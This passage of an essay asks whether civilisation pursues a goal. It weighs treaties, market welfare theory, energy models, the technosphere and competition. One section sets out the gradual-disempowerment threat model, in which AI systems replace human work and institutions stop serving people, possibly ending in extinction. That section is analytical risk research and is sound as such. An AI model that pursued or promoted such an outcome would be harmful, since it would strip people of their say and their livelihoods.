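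This looks a lot like the pursuit of a goal. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again, so the system recovered from a disturbance. Governments have also used varied means, including limits on trade with countries outside the treaty and a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. As a last resort, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds countries that voted against it. On this one subject, the members of the treaty come close to being a group agent.

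But we can explain most of this without a global agent. The American government estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would be well worth the cost to the United States even if no other country joined in. The trade limits then made it expensive for others to stay out. Self-interested states bargaining with one another could have reached much the same treaty, so the ozone case does badly on the fourth test for a goal, which requires evidence against rival explanations.

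Climate change is a better case for telling the two explanations apart, because what is best for the world differs more from what is best for each country. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and each can spend $1 billion on cutting emissions. Each billion prevents $5 billion of damage, spread evenly across the world. A single agent in charge of all 100 would spend $100 billion to prevent $500 billion of damage. A country deciding for itself would gain only $50 million from spending its own $1 billion, so it wouldn't spend the money unless it could get others to act in return.

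The record looks more like the second of these. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement they set the aim of keeping warming well below 2 degrees. Yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in the early 1990s to about 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century, or 2.3 to 2.5 degrees if governments kept every promise. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

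The procedures are weaker too. Climate conferences decide by consensus, which gives each country something close to a veto. The philosopher Allan Gibbard looked for a way round Arrow's theorem and found that if we relax the second condition slightly, so that the group's indifference between options need not be consistent, there is a set of members who each hold a veto. The group prefers one option to another when all of these members do, but has no definite preference when they disagree. Climate talks have often stalled in this way.

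We can't tell from emissions figures alone whether humankind is a single agent that cares more about cheap energy than about the climate, a weak-willed one, like a smoker who keeps promising to give up, or not a single agent at all. But to predict what a country will do at the next conference, it helps to know how much coal it has, how rich it is and how badly floods threaten it. Knowing what humankind prefers would add very little. National interests also explain much of the fall since 2015 in the warming that experts expect, because solar and wind power have become cheap enough for countries to want them even apart from the climate.

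## What civilisation could be said to pursue

National interests explain most of what governments have done about the climate, but civilisation could still have a goal that no government has adopted. Writers have suggested that it satisfies people's preferences, uses more and more energy, keeps itself going, or spreads whatever competes best.

The argument that civilisation pursues people's preferences starts with everyday shopping. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cup of coffee. People in rich cities can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them looking after their own interests, keep a complicated supply chain running with nobody in charge of it.

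### What an ideal market maximises

The economist Takashi Negishi worked out what such a system maximises under ideal conditions. An economy is in competitive equilibrium when supply matches demand at the going prices, everyone has bought the best things they can afford, and every firm is making as much profit as it can. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that an economy in this state maximises a weighted sum:

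welfare = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility from what they consume, α₁ is their weight, and so on. Harsanyi's theorem led to a sum of the same form but left the weights open, whereas here the market sets them. A person's weight is larger when an extra pound would add less to their utility, as is usually true of the rich. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that if utility is the logarithm of lifetime wealth, each person's weight is simply their wealth. It objects that good policy would count everyone's utility equally.

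Suppose Lena and Omar share an island with 100 apples and 100 fish. Lena starts with all the apples and 50 of the fish, and Omar has the other 50 fish. Each gets a utility of ln(apples) + ln(fish). In equilibrium one apple trades for one fish, so Lena's goods are worth 150 fish and Omar's are worth 50. She swaps 25 apples for 25 fish, which leaves her with 75 of each and him with 25 of each. That division maximises:

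0.75 × Lena's utility + 0.25 × Omar's utility

With equal weights, the best division would give them 50 of each. If Lena had lost 50 apples to Omar at cards before they traded, the weights would have been equal, and the same market would have maximised a different sum.

This brings back a version of the triviality argument. Negishi's proof in effect adjusts the weights until everyone can just afford what they get, so we learn the economy's "goal" only by working out where the economy ends up. But the result is not trivial, because it rules out any outcome in which one person could gain without anyone else losing, and real economies often produce such outcomes.

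They do so partly because Negishi assumed that each person's utility depends only on what that person consumes. Suppose that after the trade Lena has some rubbish. She can give up an apple to dispose of it safely, or tip it into the stream for nothing and spoil 10 of Omar's fish. If she tips it into the stream, the apple she keeps adds about 0.01 to the weighted sum and his loss subtracts about 0.13, so the sum falls even though her utility counts for three times as much as his. Economists call a loss like Omar's an externality.

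Omar would gladly give Lena two apples to dispose of the rubbish safely. She would then have 76 apples instead of 75, and he would have 23 apples and 25 fish instead of 25 apples and 15 fish. Since both would be better off, tipping isn't the best outcome under any positive weights. A market is missing because nobody owns the stream, so nobody can sell the right to keep it clean. Two people on an island could talk about it, but millions of strangers who share a river will find that much harder, and someone born in 2150 can't pay us to leave coal in the ground.

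### Treating an economy as one consumer

Economists often model a whole economy as a single consumer, which would make it easy to say what the economy is pursuing. This works on the island because Lena and Omar divide their spending in the same way. It would fail if Lena bought only apples and Omar bought only fish, with each apple or fish costing one coin. If she had 80 coins and he had 20, they would buy 80 apples and 20 fish, but if the amounts were swapped, they would buy 20 apples and 80 fish. Both baskets cost 100 coins, so a single consumer with 100 coins and settled tastes would have no reason to switch from one to the other.

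Price changes also move money between people, as when a rise in the price of fish makes fishermen richer. As a result, a group's demand can behave very differently from an individual's, as the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem showed in the 1970s. Kirman (1992) explains in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that an economy's total demand is sure to keep only three properties of an individual's demand. It has no sudden jumps as prices change, total spending matches the value of what people have to sell, and only relative prices matter. Almost any pattern with these properties could come from a group of ordinary consumers. The group may choose one basket of goods when it could have had another, and later choose the second when it could have had the first.

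The theorem shows only what could happen, and real economies may be more orderly. But Kirman's further objection applies even if an economy does act like one consumer. In an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, this imaginary consumer buys exactly what the real people buy between them, yet it prefers the first of two situations when every one of those people prefers the second. We could therefore find the "preferences" that best predict an economy's purchases and still be wrong about what would satisfy anyone in it.

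Preference satisfaction does well on some of the four tests for a goal. When a harvest fails, the price rises, and merchants bring in food from elsewhere. People have also met the same want by different means, lighting their homes with tallow, whale oil, gas and electricity. And we can predict that a new town will soon have somewhere to buy bread, without knowing who will open the shop.

The view that civilisation pursues what people want does worse against rival goals, because what people can pay for often fits the evidence better. In the 1990s the maker of eflornithine, a drug that cures sleeping sickness, stopped making it for that disease because most patients were too poor for it to be profitable. In 2000 a cream containing the same drug went on sale in the United States for removing women's facial hair. Production for sleeping sickness restarted in 2001, after pressure from Médecins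 Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization. Giving much more weight to what rich people want explains the cream. To explain why production restarted, we also have to include what campaigners and health officials wanted, and they were not acting as customers.

### Civilisation as a heat engine

The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett leaves preferences out of his account. His model rests on the idea, stated in *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016), that civilisation is effectively a heat engine and economic wealth is a measure of its power. Civilisation uses most of its energy to keep going and a small surplus to grow. *Past production constrains current energy demands* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2020) estimates that this surplus is currently about 0.01 per cent of the energy civilisation uses.

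Their central equation is:

E = λ × W

In the relation E = λW, E is the rate at which the world uses energy, W is the total of everything the world economy has ever produced, adjusted for inflation, and λ is a constant. In data for 1980 to 2017, λ stayed close to 5.9 gigawatts per trillion dollars at 2010 prices. By 2017, W was roughly 3,400 trillion dollars, which gives 3,400 × 5.9, or about 20,000 gigawatts, close to the actual rate of energy use.

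Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2022), in *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*, extended the data to cover 1970 to 2019. W and energy use grew almost equally in that time, 2.7-fold and 2.8-fold. Yearly production grew faster, 4.5-fold, but they conclude that the economy isn't becoming less dependent on energy, because today's energy use supports everything that people built in the past.

If λ is constant, greater efficiency makes energy use grow faster. W grows each year by that year's production, so an economy that produces more from each unit of energy adds to W more quickly, and E must rise in proportion. Between 1980 and 2010 the model implied that energy use would grow by 2.09 per cent a year, and it actually grew by 1.98 per cent. Between 2010 and 2017 the model implied 2.40 per cent a year, but actual growth was 1.60 per cent. Garrett and colleagues don't know the reason for this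 gap, and suggest that the period may be too short or the inflation figures wrong. They say that a sustained fall in λ would be evidence that production was separating from energy use.

The good fit over 50 years is weak evidence that W and energy use are connected. W is a running total, so it rises smoothly, and energy use has also risen fairly smoothly. Any two quantities that both grow by about 2 per cent a year will keep a steady ratio, whether or not they are connected. *Economics for the future* (Hagens, 2020) uses a different rule, borrowed from biology, in which energy use scales with yearly production to the power of ¾. For a 4.5-fold rise in production, that rule predicts a 3.1-fold rise in energy use, close to the actual 2.8-fold rise.

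Counting everything ever produced is also odd. A restaurant meal from 1975 is still part of W, although nobody has benefited from it for decades. Garrett and colleagues accept that W can't literally be wealth for this reason, but argue that the equation would still hold if a steady share of production went into growth. That share would fall to zero if the economy stopped growing. People would still produce food and replace worn-out roads, so W would keep rising while energy use did not, and λ could no longer be constant. The model therefore describes a growing civilisation and can't show that civilisation has to grow.

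Brian Hanley is the model's sharpest critic, but he finds its physics promising. In *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'* (2025), he rebuilt the historical data and found that people used much less energy before 1970 than the model assumes, so the ratio was not constant over the longer term. He thought the relation probably did hold after 1970. The journal rejected the critique, partly because the editors found it unclear, and invited him to rewrite and resubmit it. A few months later, in *Toward better understanding of energy in economics* (2025), he argued that the ratio has drifted since 1970 as well. In his view it cannot be constant, because it depends on the efficiency of more than 359 million firms that keep changing what they make and how. Garrett adapted his model from one for snowflakes, which, unlike firms, grow by a single unchanging process.

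Nolthenius (2025) checked the ratio independently in *A response to the Hanley submission critique* and found it essentially constant since 1970. Blair Fix, who reviewed Hanley's critique, doubts that the data can settle the matter. Economists infer production from flows of money, and there are many defensible ways to do this, so Fix expects the ratio to depend heavily on the choice of data set. There is therefore fairly good evidence that W and energy use have risen together for half a century, but much weaker evidence for a law linking them.

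### A superorganism and its purpose

Garrett's engine has no goal, but Hagens comes closer to describing one. He argues that people who cooperate to make money, and then spend it on comfort and status, have together become a "mindless, energy hungry" superorganism. He compares it to a flock of starlings, whose patterns emerge because each bird follows a few simple rules about its neighbours. In his view, nobody steers the economy, not even billionaires or politicians. He writes that the superorganism has survival instincts that override those of its members, but also that it can't plan and isn't intelligent.

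Energy use recovers well from disturbances. It fell in the financial crisis of 2009 and again in the pandemic of 2020, and each time it soon passed its old level. Civilisation has also found many sources of energy, from firewood to uranium. But Hagens's own account explains both facts without assuming that civilisation has a goal of using energy. People want warm houses and holidays, these things take energy, and a barrel of oil does as much work as a labourer could in several years, at a tiny fraction of the cost. If people could have the same houses and holidays with half the energy, few would mind using less.

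Peter Haff, who gave the technosphere its name, says it has a purpose. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) proposes a "rule of agency", under which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. He adds that this doesn't imply consciousness or intention. On his account, the parts of a system must act in ways that support it, and the system compels them to do so or rewards them for it. An office worker, for example, needs a salary to pay the rent and so spends the day keeping some small part of the technosphere running.

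The worker's day fits Haff's account well, but the rule is too broad. If every system has the purpose of surviving, so does a hurricane, and we learn nothing specific about civilisation. As with the biosphere, survival is also compatible with almost anything civilisation might do next. And states have spent vast sums on nuclear weapons that could destroy most of the technosphere within hours. Haff could reply that states built these weapons to protect themselves, but then the purpose is each state's own survival rather than the technosphere's.

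Haff's more useful claim is that people need growing amounts of energy to improve their lives and prepare for dangers such as pandemics and asteroids, but that no system can increase its energy use for ever. As a compromise, he suggests that people accept growth and try to direct it towards uses such as medicine and removing carbon from the air. This assumes that people can steer the technosphere to some extent, although he describes it as largely beyond human control.

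### Competition that nobody chose

Perhaps civilisation spreads whatever competes best, whether or not people like it. Customs, skills and institutions change as people copy some and drop others, a process known as cultural evolution. Farming is an example. Hagens notes that it began independently in at least seven places after the climate warmed about 11,000 years ago. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers came to outnumber foragers and pushed them out of much of the world.

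Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes many cases in which competition leads to results that none of the competitors want. In one of them, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month to run. If n farms go without filters, the monthly profits are:

with a filter: 700 − n

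without a filter: 1,000 − n

If everyone runs a filter, every farm earns $700. A farmer who switches one off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste, so each has a reason to do it. Once all 1,000 farmers have done so, nobody earns anything. Alexander argues more generally that when people compete hard for one thing, they come under pressure to sacrifice whatever doesn't help them get it, and anyone who refuses tends to lose to someone who makes the sacrifice.

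He also asks why the world isn't much worse than it is, and gives four answers. Sometimes resources are plentiful, so competition is mild. Physical limits restrict exploitation, as when a slave owner has to let slaves sleep. Firms compete to please customers and politicians to please voters, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want. And people can coordinate, for example by passing a law requiring every farm to run its filter.

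The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how fishermen at Alanya, in Turkey, stopped fighting over the best places to fish. They drew lots for named spots and moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Anyone who cheated was easy to catch, because the person whose turn it was would be there. Such rules are needed because people compete, but their success shows that competition doesn't always decide the outcome.

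"Whatever competes best" also risks being true by definition, since we usually identify the best competitor by looking at what spread. The idea predicts something only if we say beforehand what gives an advantage, as Alexander does by specifying the cost of a filter. Even then, the farmers' incentives explain the result, and nothing in the lake adjusts its behaviour to make the water dirty. Firms also compete for profit, parties for votes and religions for converts, and success in one contest may not help in another.

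### If institutions stopped needing people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander considers what would happen if machines took over the competition. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humankind, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the final customer, a mother, wants to drive her child to football. He then replaces these people with programs and robots, until nobody's wants are involved and the company still makes money.

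Kulveit and colleagues develop this worry into an argument about institutions in general. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing. Kulveit and colleagues believe this dependence matters more than we realise, because we have never seen a society without it.

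They support this with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for work had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century when they wrote. People are thus both the main workers and the main customers, and their pay funds much of what they buy. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, people would earn less in wages and have less power as customers.

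On their account, this could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose to rivals that didn't. Young people would have less reason to learn skills that machines were about to take over. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens content. Each change would also make the others harder to resist, since companies could use their profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion.

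In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming. The researchers think this could end in extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

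States that live on oil offer a partial test, because they don't depend much on taxing their citizens' work. In several, a small elite has taken most of the money. Some Gulf monarchies pay for generous services but give their citizens little say, which resembles the milder outcome. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. So institutions can keep serving people for decades after the state's need for those people's work has weakened, at least if the institutions were in good order beforehand. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, whereas Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if states didn't need them.

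People might notice the danger and act together to stop it, as they have with other dangers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would have to act through the same governments and media that were changing. Building AI systems that faithfully do what their owners want would help, since everyone could then have a capable and loyal adviser. But it wouldn't solve the problem of the fish farms, because a thousand loyal advisers could each correctly tell their own farmer to switch off the filter. The advisers would have to help their owners negotiate and enforce agreements, and it is hard to say whether they would be better at that than at helping them compete.

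*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and similar ones for assuming, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a reasonable criticism of a forecast, since wars, laws or shortages could interrupt the process. It is a weaker objection to the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them, which could be true even if AI stopped improving.

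That claim would help with the fourth test. So far, an economy that pursued people's preferences would have behaved much like one that merely depended on their work. If machines could do the work, the two would behave differently, and we could tell which we had by seeing whether shops still filled with things people want or factories mostly made parts for other factories.

### Where the candidates disagree

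Falling birth rates count against the idea that civilisation pursues growth for its own sake, though energy use can still rise if each person uses more. Hagens argues that the superorganism needs more consumers, and therefore more babies, and he calls a "baby strike" unlikely. But the United Nations estimates that the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two, and that it is below the level needed to replace the population in more than half of all countries. Several governments have offered parents money to have more children, with little effect.

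Falling birth rates fit people's preferences better, although many people in rich countries say they want more children than they have. Competition can explain almost any result here. Small families have spread because people copy them, while the Amish, who have large families, double their numbers about every 20 years, and a supporter of the competition explanation could cite either as the better competitor.

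The evidence from energy efficiency is less decisive. If civilisation pursued energy use, we would expect it to put all the energy it saves into further growth, and total use has kept rising. But the world got about 1.6 times as much production from each unit of energy in 2019 as in 1970, and after 2010 energy use grew more slowly than Garrett's model implies. Countries also turn down energy they could have. Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023, although they still worked and energy had recently been very expensive. We can explain the closures by what German voters and politicians wanted, but hardly by civilisation pursuing energy use.

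Treaties and laws against profitable pollution are the hardest cases to explain by competition. Alexander's fish-farming example would lead us to expect the makers of CFCs to defeat the ozone treaty, but they didn't. Lead in petrol was cheap and useful, but it damaged children's brains, and country after country banned it until Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Carbon dioxide is a counterexample, because stopping emissions costs much more and competition has so far had more influence on the result.

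| Candidate | Recovery after disturbance | Varied routes | Better prediction than mechanism alone | Evidence against rival goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | Good for things people can buy | Yes | Often, for particular goods | Mixed: explains bans on lead, but not neglect of the poor unless we weight people by wealth |
| Energy use | Good after 2009 and 2020 | Yes | Slight: what people buy explains most of it | Weak: countries close working power stations |
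| Survival | Good so far | Yes | No | None: fits anything short of collapse |
| Spread of the best competitor | Fair: cheating returns when enforcement slips | Yes | Only if we name the advantage beforehand | Weak: fits both large and small families |

No single goal fits civilisation as a whole. Satisfying people's preferences comes closest, provided we give more weight to people with money and power and leave out most of those who can't take part, such as future generations. But even this fails where people's interests clash and no market or agreement connects them. The rise in energy use is better described as a tendency than a goal, and competition as a process that sometimes helps and sometimes stops people getting what they want.

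The various goals of people, firms and states describe what civilisation pursues better than any single goal does. Knowing that a firm wants profit, or that a government wants to win the next election, often lets us predict what it will do. Adding a goal for civilisation as a whole would improve those predictions only if civilisation sometimes corrected its course in ways that its members' goals could not explain, and nobody has yet found a clear example.
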